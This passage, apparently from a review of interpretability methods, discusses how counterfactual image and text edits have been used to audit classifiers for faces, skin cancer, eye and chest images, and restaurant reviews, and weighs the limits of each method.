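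Removing 29 percent of the images for quality broke up many of the matched sets of eight, and some of the remaining faces differed in unintended ways. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's error from all the rated attributes together. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one attribute with the others held fixed. The method works only for attributes that someone has rated, and only if their effects roughly add up. Beards and makeup also influence whether a face looks male or female, so the gender coefficient estimates only the effect that remains after accounting for them.

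### Where the two analyses disagreed

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two classifiers of their own, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset designed to be more balanced. The method needs only the classifiers' outputs. On the parliament photographs, both classifiers made significantly more errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems did.

On the generated faces, both again made more errors on women than on men, but skin tone had no consistent effect. For example, the error rate for women with long hair was about the same whether their skin was light or dark. Short hair raised the error rate for women. In the regression, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects. Balakrishnan and colleagues plot 17 coefficients in order of size, and those for dark and light skin come last.

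The analysis of photographs suggests adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while the analysis of generated faces suggests adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, more children, and possibly more older people.

Both results can be true. The classifiers did fail more often on the dark-skinned women in the photographs, which would matter to those women whatever the cause, while the experiment tested which attributes produce the errors. Its result applies only to the two research classifiers. Balakrishnan and colleagues chose not to test commercial systems, which can change without notice, so those in the original audit may well have responded to skin tone.

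A more serious reason for doubt is that the method tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the ratings. They point out that a classifier could use the earrings to do unusually well on dark-skinned women. That could hide a real effect of skin tone in the group where the two analyses disagree, and the regression can't correct for it because nobody rated earrings.

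The method also tended to add beards when it lengthened men's hair, which may be why long hair did not raise the error rate for men. Beards were on the list, so the regression could at least partly account for them.

### Missing attributes

A feature's estimated effect can depend heavily on which features people rate. In the two-feature example, suppose the edit meant to raise x₂ by 1 also raises x₁ by 0.9. If people rate only x₂, regressing the logit on their ratings gives x₂ a slope of 2.7. If they rate both features, and the two don't always change in the same proportion, the regression gives x₁ a slope of 3 and x₂ a slope of 0.

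If the generator never changes the missing attribute, the experiment doesn't falsely credit another attribute, but it doesn't reveal the missing one either. Nobody would have listed a copyright tag as a possible reason for recognizing a horse without already suspecting it. StylEx and DISSECT can find features that the investigator had not thought of. But an experiment with listed attributes also shows which ones had no effect, which AttFind leaves out.

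Human ratings also miss changes that people can't see, and Balakrishnan and colleagues note that even subtle artifacts can affect a classifier.

When an experiment tests enough attributes, some will appear to matter by chance. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) tests how facial attributes affect five detectors of AI-generated faces. It generates faces with every combination of its attributes and corrects its significance threshold for 250 tests.

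Later experiments on faces added attributes and ratings. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) tests three public face-recognition models on 48,000 pairs of generated faces, using 555,000 human judgments. These include judgments of whether two images show the same person, because a generated face has no true identity.

*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used 18,000 faces from the same line of work to study CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text such as "a photo of a friendly person". The faces vary separately in age, gender, race, smiling, lighting and pose, and nine people rated each attribute of each image. Changing the smile altered CLIP's scores more than changing the age did, and the effects of lighting and age did not differ significantly (p = 0.06).

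An audit that ignores expression and lighting could therefore attribute their effects to age or race. Reaj and Fahad (2025), in *GANDiff-FR*, likewise attribute 42 percent of the remaining bias in face recognition to illumination. Even among the carefully rated faces, Hausladen and colleagues found small differences in brightness between the gender and race groups, and the effects of these differences could be mistaken for effects of gender or race.

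### Edits written by people

People can edit text by hand, which gives a reference answer for testing explanation methods. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only the food, service, ambiance or noise changed, giving 15,089 texts including the originals. Five other people labeled each text, and 99 percent of the edits had the intended effect on the label. An explanation method estimates how much an edit changes a sentiment model's output, and its error is the distance between that estimate and the actual change. Most of the methods, including TCAV, did worse than a simple baseline that needs only the model's outputs. The baseline finds another real review with the aspect labels the edit would have had, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for that review and the original.

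Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that a human rewrite only approximates the text that would have existed if the concept had been different. For each of three tasks, such as screening CVs, they define a causal model of at least eight concepts and have GPT-4o write a text from the concept values. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, update every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same background details. The best explanation method they compared again substitutes a similar existing text, this time chosen by a separate network trained on the task. It had an average error of 0.34, where zero is perfect, and ranked pairs of effects correctly 74 percent of the time. Counterfactuals written by a language model had performed best on CEBaB, but here they had an error of 0.55 and ranked 49 percent of pairs correctly, about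 as well as guessing.

However, the reference effects in *LIBERTy* do not isolate the features a model uses, because changing one attribute can also change others. In the CV task, gender affects education and work experience, so changing the applicant's gender can also change the degree in the text. A model that uses only education would therefore show an effect of gender. That effect is real for the simulated applicants, and an employer might want to know about it, but removing every mention of gender from the CVs would not change the model's decisions. The reference effects in CEBaB come closer to testing which features a model uses, because people tried to keep everything else the same when they changed an attribute.

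*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses the same kind of edit to test a language model's explanations of its own answers. It changes one concept in a question, measures how far the distribution of answers shifts, and compares that shift with how often the explanations mention the concept.

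## Medical classifiers examined with generated images and expert readers

Balakrishnan and colleagues could pay crowd workers to rate their generated faces because almost anyone can judge whether a face has long hair. Medical images need expert readers. A layperson may see only a smudge in a blue-white veil, a hazy patch that dermatologists treat as a sign of melanoma. In two studies, specialists described what had changed in generated medical images and judged whether the change made medical sense.

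### Five melanoma classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers on telling melanomas from benign lesions that resemble them. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model. ModelDerm is the 2018 version of an academic model, and a later version received approval for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are phone apps. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, imitates the winning entry of a 2020 competition but uses three networks instead of 90.

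The researchers generated the counterfactuals with a modified version of Progressive Exaggeration. Its training uses the classifier's probabilities and input gradients. Computing the gradients required the classifier's full weights, so an outsider who can only submit photographs to an app could not use this method. For the two apps, the researchers unpacked the installation files, extracted the networks and rebuilt them in software that calculates gradients. ModelDerm adjusts each image's contrast in a way that has no useful gradient, so they substituted an approximation. The rebuilt model's outputs had a correlation of 0.96 with the original's. The audit excluded classifiers from other developers, who declined to share their weights.

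DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. The ISIC collection has 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. Fitzpatrick17k supplied 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

A generator made two versions of each original image, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The dermatologists compared these versions with each other, not with the original. If a generator slightly blurs every image it makes, both versions have the same blur, so nobody will mistake it for a reason behind the prediction.

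The researchers also tested their main change to the method, a discriminator that does not receive the requested score. They trained a classifier on images without red dots, so it could not have learned to associate the dots with melanoma. They put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generators. A generator trained with the original kind of discriminator altered the dot, which would have misled an investigator about what the classifier relied on, while a generator trained with the new discriminator left the dot unchanged.

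This is good evidence that the change helps, because the dot was perfectly correlated with melanoma. But the paper shows example images and does not report how often each generator altered the dot. A dot in the corner is also easy to separate from a lesion, while two properties of the same lesion, such as its darkness and number of colors, might be much harder to separate.

### From descriptions to counts

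Two board-certified dermatologists first rejected images with visible artifacts. The researchers also required the two versions of each image to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold. They kept an original image only if its counterfactuals passed for all five classifiers, so that all five could be compared on the same lesions. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical images, or 960 pairs across the classifiers.

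The dermatologists then worked independently. For each pair, they chose the image more likely to show a melanoma, listed every attribute that differed, and recorded which image had more of each. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which image the classifier had labeled malignant. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so reading all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

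The dermatologists first described the differences in their own words. After each dermatologist had read 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a list of attributes, combining "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent", for example. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the list or type something new, so they could still report unexpected features.

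An attribute's score for a classifier is the share of readings that mention it in a given direction. Suppose 100 pairs receive two readings each, and 60 of the 200 readings mention more hair in the benign image while 20 mention more hair in the malignant one. Hair then scores 0.30 in the benign direction and 0.10 in the malignant direction. Because the first score is more than twice the second, the audit would list hair as mainly a benign attribute. If the counts were 60 and 40, it would list no main direction.

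These scores do not measure how strongly an attribute affects the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues note that they also depend on how many images the attribute is relevant to, what the generator tends to draw, and how easily dermatologists notice the change. A faint change with a large effect on the output could get a low score.

### What changed in the images

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The table gives the main results.

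| Attribute | Usual direction | Where it appeared | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | All five classifiers | Recognized sign |
| More colors in the lesion | Malignant | All five | Recognized sign |
| Atypical pigment network | Malignant | DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Recognized sign |
| Blue-white veil | Malignant | Mainly SIIM-ISIC | Recognized sign |
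| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varies by classifier | Several | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in guidelines |
| Prominent skin grooves | Benign | Scanoma and ModelDerm | Doubtful |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones | Several | Doubtful |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Varies by classifier | Most | Probably lighting or color balance |
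| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant | All five, most often SIIM-ISIC | Lighting, camera settings or skin tone |

ModelDerm was probably an exception because its training data contained no dermoscopic images. The most worrying result is the one for darker surrounding skin. The images cannot show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone or to lighting, but either could harm patients with dark skin, because camera makers often tune cameras to reproduce light skin well. SIIM-ISIC, whose counterfactuals most often changed how dark the surrounding skin looked, was trained only on images of light skin.

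Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image looked more malignant, even though other classifiers were more accurate. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on a third collection of 282 images, which became public only after the researchers had obtained the classifiers.

### Changing the color of real images

DeGrave and colleagues wanted to confirm their findings by changing one attribute at a time, but they had no reliable way to add a feature such as an atypical pigment network without altering anything else. They could change color on its own, so they used a standard formula to shift the color of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded how each classifier's output changed. This test needs only the classifier's scores and no generator.

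The results matched the direction of the earlier findings. For example, pinker images received lower melanoma scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma. The dermatologists' counts predicted the size of an effect less well. They had noted pinker skin most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42 percent of pairs, but the color shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm, whose output fell by 0.17.

The formula changes the color of the lesion and the surrounding skin together, so the test shows that the classifiers use the image's overall color, but it doesn't show which part of the image matters. A phone's automatic color correction makes much the same change, so it could also affect the classifiers' output. No similar test supports the other attributes in the table.

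The researchers also retrained a generator for Scanoma, and the same main attributes changed again. This result is unlikely to be due to chance in one training run, though two generators of the same design could still share a bias.

### StylEx on eight medical tasks

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. Doctors can do some of the tasks from the same images, such as detecting a cataract, but not others. For instance, ophthalmologists do not normally judge a patient's sex from the retina.

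The researchers train a classifier, train a StylEx generator with it, search the generator's StyleSpace for coordinates that change the classifier's output, and show the results to a panel of experts. As in the original StylEx, training the generator requires the classifier's input gradients, but the search requires only its probabilities. The paper also mentions matching the classifier's internal activations, which would go beyond black-box access, but the loss formula in its supplement uses only the outputs.

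According to the supplement to the 2023 preprint (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues), the researchers searched the generator's 5,952 style coordinates after discarding the 2,048 in its first two layers, which tended to make crude and unrealistic changes. They moved each remaining coordinate up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's probability changed by more than 0.15. To pass, a coordinate had to cause such a change in at least roughly 10 percent of images in both classes or 20 percent in one, and it had to push the prediction in opposite directions when moved up and down. The second condition removes many unrealistic edits but, as in AttFind, it also excludes features that raise the prediction when moved either way.

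The classifiers for most tasks also predicted the patient's sex and whether the patient was over 60. The researchers could therefore check whether an attribute that changed the main prediction also changed these outputs. If it did, that might point to a confounder, a factor such as age or sex that links an attribute to a disease without the attribute being a sign of it.

The panel for the eye images consisted of two ophthalmologists, two machine-learning engineers, two researchers who study social influences on health, a specialist in how people use technology, and a scientist with experience across medical fields. For X-rays, a radiologist replaced the ophthalmologists. A clinician first described each attribute from five animated examples. The social scientists then added their interpretations, everyone read all the notes, and the panel discussed them together. The panel saw the change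 in prediction alongside each animation, so its reading was not blind, unlike the dermatologists'.

### What the panel concluded

In the table, AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | AUC | Change that raised the prediction | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflection from the retina | Known signs |
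| Low hemoglobin | 0.79 | Less visible vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign |
| | | Thicker eyeliner | Likely confounder |
| Poorly controlled diabetes | 0.70 | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Likely effect of patient selection |
| | | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly a new sign |
| Smoking | 0.71 | Wider retinal veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower retinal arteries | Known association |
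| Male sex, from the retina | 0.94 | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Unexplained, contrary to earlier research |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 0.97 | Larger left ventricle; wider central chest | Known signs |
| | | Darker image | Likely confounder |
| Black race, from a chest X-ray | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Cause unclear |
| | | Smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones | Likely confounders |

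The eyeliner result is the easiest to understand because low hemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and women are more likely to wear eyeliner. Adding eyeliner raised the classifier's predictions of both female sex and low hemoglobin. The ophthalmologist connected the attribute to sex, whereas an engineer might only have labeled it "eye makeup". Other panel members asked whether the effect would appear with darker skin or other colors of eyeliner.

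The darker X-rays probably come from portable machines. Hospital staff use these at the bedside for patients too ill to stand, and the exposure varies more than in a radiology room. The panel's explanation is reasonable, but the published paper is inconsistent about the attribute. Its results describe darker, overexposed images, while its abstract mentions underexposure, and someone trying to fix the classifier would need to know which is right.

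Experts can find a plausible explanation for either direction of an effect. The pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age. Before the medical experts knew which way the prediction moved, they expected the ring to accompany poorly controlled diabetes, but it made the classifier less likely to predict poor control. Researchers who knew the dataset then pointed out that patients with severe diabetic eye disease had left the screening program, so the older patients who remained were healthier. Plots of the data supported this explanation.

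Something similar happened with collarbones, which appear higher on portable X-rays. Higher collarbones lowered the classifier's prediction of Black race. The panel had expected the opposite, because Black patients are hospitalized more often and so were expected to have more portable images. In this dataset, however, 76 percent of White patients' images had the front-to-back orientation typical of portable machines, compared with 69 percent of Black patients' images, which fits the classifier's behavior. In both cases, the useful evidence came from checking the data after the first explanation had failed.

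Lang and colleagues present all these results as hypotheses about signals correlated with the predictions, and state that their method "was not designed to assess causality". They are right to be cautious about disease, because these results don't show that diabetes causes a pale eyelid margin. The effect on the classifier is a separate question, since moving a StyleSpace coordinate does change the classifier's output.

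It is less certain that the effect comes from the feature the panel named. The eyeliner coordinate might also darken the lashes, and the classifier might respond only to the lashes. Drawing eyeliner on real photographs with ordinary editing software would help test this, but the paper reports no such test. The panel suggested repeating the analysis separately for men and women, which would help show why eyeliner is associated with low hemoglobin, but not whether the classifier responds to eyeliner or lashes.

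### What expert readers can and cannot establish

Experts can describe images in terms that developers and researchers can act on. Once the panel connects dark X-rays with portable machines, developers can train separate models for portable and standard images, as Lang and colleagues suggest. Similarly, a researcher can test color balance directly once dermatologists describe an image as uniformly pinker. Experts can also tell developers which dependencies are worrying, provided the classifier really has them.

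A feature's medical plausibility is poor evidence that the classifier uses it. If the red-dot test were repeated with a blue-white veil in place of the dot, the generator with the original discriminator might add the veil to malignant images even when the classifier ignored it, and dermatologists would record a sensible medical feature. A generator that imitates real disease will tend to produce features that doctors recognize. The same doubt applies to the rediscovery of known signs, which Lang and colleagues treat as a positive control.

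Conversely, a classifier can use a feature that makes no medical sense, as the color test showed for image tint. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes a more direct test by other researchers, who compared the outputs of an approved skin-cancer classifier before and after patients' skin was marked with surgical ink. The classifier relied partly on the ink, which a panel that dismissed implausible features would have missed.

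Plausibility also influenced which attributes Lang and colleagues' panel saw. Across the eight tasks, 42 attributes passed the automatic search, but the panel had time to discuss only 15. One expert in each field chose them, partly for clarity and partly for whether the change looked physiologically plausible. The high share of recognizable signs in the table is therefore little evidence about the classifiers. A random sample from all 42, including those that experts could not describe, would have been more informative. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that there were some attributes experts could not describe.

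The dermatology audit had less of this problem because its readers recorded every difference they noticed, without knowing the classifier's answer. But they could record only what they could see and put into words, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that the audit may have missed patterns specific to AI. The classifier that predicts sex from the retina probably relies on such patterns, at least in part. DeGrave mentions a study that predicted sex with some success from a hand-built set of retinal measurements, but it is unclear whether neural networks use the same measurements.

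The wording of the dermatology audit became more careful over time. The preprint states that three classifiers "base their decisions in part on atypical pigment networks". The corresponding sentence in DeGrave's thesis states only that the counterfactuals for those classifiers displayed such networks. The evidence supports the thesis's wording, since nobody changed a pigment network without changing the rest of the image. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), also replaced "reasoning processes" in the original title with "inference processes".

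### The generator's influence on the explanation

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to using a generator at all, on the grounds that it explains one black box with another. An edited image may show what the classifier responds to, but it may also show what the generator learned about typical images or a side effect of its training. They add that a realistic picture of disease can hide the specific evidence that changed the prediction.

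Their alternative edits images without a generator. It uses ReX, a tool that covers parts of an image, checks whether the predicted class changes, and repeats the process with smaller parts until it finds a small set of pixels that is enough for the prediction. As the paper describes it, the method needs only predicted labels. To explain why a classifier called a brain scan healthy, it works as follows:

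1. It finds the most similar scan that the classifier called diseased, and looks up the pixels that ReX found to be responsible for that prediction.
2. It marks a small rectangle at the corresponding place in the healthy scan.
3. It moves the brightness of each pixel in the rectangle step by step towards the values found in the diseased scan, and checks the classifier's label after each step.
4. If the label does not change before the image has changed too much, it tries a larger rectangle. Once the label changes, it smooths the outline of the edit.

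Kelly and colleagues compared this method with GANterfactual and with MoPaDi, which is based on a diffusion model. They used 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that the classifiers had labeled negative. An edit counted as a success only if it changed the label and stayed within a given distance of the original on LPIPS, the perceptual measure that StylEx also uses. Their best version succeeded on 85 percent of the brain scans at a distance of 0.25 and on 67 percent of the skin images at 0.48. It did better than the generators when only small changes were allowed, but on skin images the generators flipped more predictions when larger ones were.

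The GAN did especially badly on the brain scans. The researchers set a limit on pixel difference that 99 percent of pairs of real scans fell within, and every one of the GAN's counterfactuals differed from its original by more than that. Its outputs also resembled one another much more than real scans do. It had apparently learned to turn every scan into nearly the same picture, which would reveal very little about why the classifier had called a particular scan healthy.

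This supports the criticism for that GAN, but it was an unusually poor generator. Kelly and colleagues trained both generative methods with default settings, and the entire brain collection contains only 3,929 images from 110 patients. Lang and colleagues used more than 100,000 images of each kind. DeGrave and colleagues adjusted their settings, and their dermatologists removed images with visible artifacts. The criticism applies more strongly to their clinical photographs, because they trained those generators on only 889 images.

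The comparison also favors images close to the original, and adversarial examples can be close without explaining anything. Kelly and colleagues did not test their method on classifiers known to use particular features, and they leave for future work whether clinicians find the images helpful.

Even without a generator, the result depends on the reference images, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, and also on the shape of the patch and the value that ReX uses to cover pixels. The method copies brightness values but not their arrangement, so it could show that a bright patch is enough for the label "tumor" without showing whether the classifier also responds to a tumor's shape or texture. Because it looks for the smallest patch that works, it is also poorly suited to finding a dependence on an image's overall color, the best-supported result of the dermatology audit.

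DeGrave and colleagues have a fairly strong reply to the criticism. They trained generators for five classifiers, using the same design, settings and images. If the pictures reflected only what the generator had learned about typical melanomas, they should have been similar for all five. Instead, pinker skin made images more benign for DeepDerm and more malignant for Scanoma. This does not rule out correlated features, because two classifiers' scores can correlate with different properties of the same images. For color, though, applying the shift to real images resolves this question without a generator.

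Lang and colleagues measured every coordinate's effect on the classifier, so the edits contain something it responds to. However, they did not compare several classifiers trained for the same task or edit any real images directly. The criticism therefore does not refute their hypotheses, but it gives another reason to test the eyeliner on real photographs before concluding that the classifier uses it.

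## Global Counterfactual Directions: searching with classifier outputs alone

DeGrave and colleagues had to extract two classifiers from phone apps because their generator needed gradients. Extraction is impossible when a company keeps the classifier on its own servers and returns only its outputs. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) needs only those outputs. It queries the classifier on several thousand variations of one image and uses the results to find a change that flips the prediction for almost every other image as well.

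### Levels of access in practice

Researchers often call a method black-box if it works with any network architecture. StylEx and Progressive Exaggeration meet that standard, and Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, describe the family that includes both as "model-agnostic". But training either generator requires gradients, which software computes by working backward through the classifier's weights. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that most recent counterfactual methods have this requirement, and that the owner of a medical classifier may have good reason to withhold gradients because they could leak private data.

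Searching without gradients takes much more computation. A single backward pass computes how the score responds to every number in a latent code. With scores alone, an investigator would have to change each number separately and query the classifier again, which takes 512 extra queries for a code of 512 numbers. This is impractical for training a generator like StylEx's, which needs a new gradient for every image at every training step.

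Methods that use only outputs therefore either keep the classifier out of the generator's training or use it only to label images. They include Sobieski and Biecek's method, Jeanneret and colleagues' TIME, and Cao and colleagues' LeapFactual. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents another, designed for commercial services that return only probabilities.

| Method | What the classifier must return | What else the investigator needs |
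|---|---|---|
| StylEx, Progressive Exaggeration | Scores and gradients | Many images, to train a generator |
| Global Counterfactual Directions | Scores | A diffusion autoencoder and one image |
| UNBOX | Scores | A language model and a text-to-image model |
| TIME | Labels | A text-to-image model and the classifier's training images |
| LeapFactual | Labels | A generator and many real or generated images |

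### The semantic code of a diffusion autoencoder

Sobieski and Biecek search the semantic code of a diffusion autoencoder, the type of generator that Kirchner and colleagues used to edit faces. In the original design, described in *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021), an encoder compresses the image into a code z of 512 numbers. A second network takes z and a noisy copy of the image and estimates the noise. Training, which uses no classifier or labels, adjusts both networks to reduce the error in this estimate, so the encoder learns to record the information that most helps remove the noise.

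The autoencoder finds the stochastic code, which holds the remaining detail, by running its generation process backward from the image. The two codes reproduce a photograph almost exactly, with an LPIPS distance of 0.011, compared with 0.168 for the best StyleGAN2 code of 512 numbers.

Preechakul and colleagues also found directions in z for attributes such as smiling and age, using the weights of linear models trained on labeled photographs, much as Balakrishnan and colleagues did with StyleGAN2.

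### From one image to a direction

Sobieski and Biecek look for a direction that changes the prediction without using labels for attributes. Their version of the loss that counterfactual searches usually minimize is

L(x̃) = f(x̃) + λ · s(x, x̃).

Here f is a score that is positive while the classifier keeps its original prediction and negative once it flips, and s is the LPIPS distance between the original image x and the edited image x̃. The procedure has five steps:

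1. Encode one source image, and keep its stochastic code fixed throughout.
2. Add a random perturbation to z, decode the result, and record the classifier's score and the LPIPS distance. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Train a small network, the proxy, to predict both numbers from the perturbed code.
4. Compute the gradient of the proxy's predicted loss at z. This is the g-direction, and moving against it should lower the loss.
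5. For any other image, try 128 step sizes along the same direction, query the classifier on each decoded image, and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The fourth step needs no access to the classifier because the investigator owns the proxy. To get more directions, Sobieski and Biecek compute the proxy's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around z. The loss curves most strongly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which they call h-directions.

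Global Counterfactual Directions tested how many queries the proxy needs by training it on growing subsets of 28,672 perturbed images. The loss of the best counterfactual was already close to its minimum at 1,024 queries and mostly stopped improving at about 8,000. Explaining each further image takes 128 queries. Each query requires decoding an image, which takes 250 passes through the denoising network, so a single explanation takes 32,000 passes.

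The proxy estimates the slope only near the source image. The perturbations have a length of about 4, but in 512 dimensions this typically moves the code only 0.18 along any particular direction, while the fifth step moves it by up to 3 along the chosen one. The queries in that step check whether the score keeps falling over this distance, as it must for the direction to work. The h-directions are less certain because 8,000 queries are far too few to determine the Hessian's 131,328 distinct entries, so its eigenvectors also depend on the design of the proxy.

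### Flip rates and transfer

Sobieski and Biecek tested the method on classifiers for smiling and age, using CelebA and its higher-resolution version, CelebA-HQ. For each classifier they derived one g-direction from one source image and applied it to the other faces. The table compares the CelebA-HQ results with those of TIME, DiME and ACE. DiME and ACE are earlier methods by Jeanneret and colleagues that use diffusion models and gradients. A separate network counted how many labeled attributes changed in each face.

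| Method | Age: flipped | Age: attributes changed | Smile: flipped | Smile: attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME (gradients) | 97.0% | 2.1 | 97.0% | 2.6 |
| ACE (gradients) | 95.0% | 1.5 | 95.0% | 1.6 |
| TIME (labels) | 89.9% | 4.2 | 97.1% | 3.0 |
| g-direction (scores) | 96.0% | 4.5 | 97.5% | 2.8 |

A single direction flips as many predictions as running a separate gradient search for every image. But for age, it changes two to three times as many attributes, which makes it harder to tell which of them mattered to the prediction. On CelebA, however, the g-directions changed about as many attributes as the gradient-based methods.

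The autoencoder for CelebA-HQ was trained on a different collection of faces, so the method doesn't need the classifier's training data. On chest X-rays, the g-direction's flip rates ranged from 74.7 percent for lung lesions to 91.4 percent for lung opacity. The h-directions were usually less effective. For smiling on CelebA-HQ, the best three h-directions flipped 91.4, 78.1 and 72.7 percent of predictions. One exception was atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where an h-direction flipped 99.2 percent and the g-direction only 78.3 percent.

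### What the directions show about the classifier

The experiments show that moving the autoencoder's latent code in a single direction changes the classifier's score in much the same way for nearly all images. Sobieski and Biecek conclude that the latent space "encodes the inference process of a given classifier". This can't be literally true, because the autoencoder was trained without the classifier, and the same space would have to encode the reasoning of every other classifier too. All the information about the classifier comes from querying it.

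Preechakul and colleagues found a direction for smiling from labels alone, and moving along it changes the whole expression. A smile classifier would probably respond to that change whether it used the teeth, the cheeks or the eyes. It is therefore not very surprising that one direction can flip almost every prediction, and many different classifiers could have such a direction.

A linear example shows how much depends on the autoencoder. Suppose the decoder computes x = Wz and the classifier's score is aᵀx. The gradient of the score with respect to the code is Wᵀa, and a step along it moves the input by

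W Wᵀ a.

If the code's coordinates are independent with unit variance and the decoder reproduces the data's covariance S, then W Wᵀ = S. The input then moves along S a, like the α factor in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method, so both features change for the predictor with logit 3x₁. But a diffusion autoencoder's coordinates need not be independent. If the code were x₁ and x₂ themselves, the step would change only x₁.

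As with StylEx, one can't tell from the flip rate which kind of generator one has. The distance term in the loss doesn't help, because the distance from the source image is smallest at the source image itself. Its slope there is zero, so in an exact calculation it doesn't affect the g-direction. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) later found that the mixing does occur with real faces when they edited a diffusion autoencoder's code along a single direction per classifier.

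The h-directions have a different weakness. In the linear example, the score has no curvature, so the Hessian reflects only the distance term, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the picture changes fastest, regardless of the classifier. Real classifiers' scores do curve, but a large eigenvalue alone is still not evidence that a direction matters to the classifier.

Sobieski and Biecek's own results also suggest that the pictures depend on more than the classifier. They derived g-directions for age from five source images. These directions flipped nearly the same share of predictions (96.4 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8) but changed the eyes and chin in visibly different ways. Even a single direction altered one woman's skin and mouth but mainly the upper lip of two men, perhaps because older men more often have mustaches. An investigator's description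 of the classifier would therefore depend on which source image they started from.

A further test casts doubt on the flip rates themselves. Using an autoencoder trained only on faces, the researchers flipped 91 percent of an ImageNet classifier's predictions from "military uniform" to "pajama" and 88 percent from "banjo" to "acoustic guitar". They present this as a sign that the method works even when the autoencoder's training data are unrepresentative. But Preechakul and colleagues warn that the codes of images unlike the training data may no longer be interpretable, and a model trained on faces is unlikely to be able to draw a guitar. The edits may well have changed colors or textures that affect the classifier's score without showing a recognizable feature.

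To separate the relevant changes from the irrelevant ones, Sobieski and Biecek add a heatmap computed from the classifier's scores alone. They generate a series of images between the original and the edited version. At each step they divide the change in the score by the change in a given pixel, then they average these ratios and multiply by the pixel's total change. But all the pixels change at once, so each one gets credit for the whole change in the score. Suppose x₁ falls from 1 to 0 while x₂ falls from 0.9 to 0, both in equal steps. The logit 3x₁ falls by 3, and the formula gives both features a credit of 3, although the correct credit for x₂ is zero. Among pixels that change, the heatmap values differ only because some pixels change less steadily than others. Sobieski and Biecek measured how concentrated the heatmap was but did not test whether the classifier used the highlighted pixels.

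### TIME, LeapFactual and UNBOX

TIME sorts the classifier's training images by predicted label. For each group, it learns an artificial word, a text embedding that makes the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion produce similar images. To edit a photograph, it converts the image into noise using the word for the current class, then generates a new image from that noise using the word for the target class. If the prediction doesn't flip, it tries stronger settings. The classifier's outputs are used only to group the images and check whether an edit succeeded, so TIME learns how the groups differ entirely from the images. Two accurate smile classifiers, one using the mouth and the other the eyes, would sort the images almost identically, so TIME would learn almost the same words for both. In the age test on CelebA-HQ, a face-recognition network failed to match about a fifth of the edited faces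 to the originals. TIME did worse on street scenes, where the classifier decides whether a car should stop or go. It flipped 81.8 percent of predictions, compared with 90.5 to 99.9 percent for gradient-based methods, and changed most of each picture. Some edits were still informative, such as one that removed red lights to turn "stop" into "go".

LeapFactual relies on flow matching, which trains a network to gradually turn random noise into the codes of real images. Cao and colleagues give this network the classifier's predicted label for each image. Running the flow backward with the current label removes what is typical of that class, and running it forward with the target label adds what is typical of the target class. The method repeats this in small steps until the label changes. On handwritten digits, 98.7 percent of its edits reached the requested class, compared with 82.8 percent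 for a gradient-based search, and they altered the digits' size and slant less. Because the method needs only labels, it could also explain the judgments of human annotators, though Cao and colleagues tested this only with CLIP as a stand-in. They argue that the backward flow removes exactly the class-related information, but that includes everything associated with the predicted label in the data. In the two-feature example, the predictor ignores x₂, yet x₂ averages 0.72 in one predicted class and −0.72 in the other, so a complete exchange would shift it by 1.44 on average.

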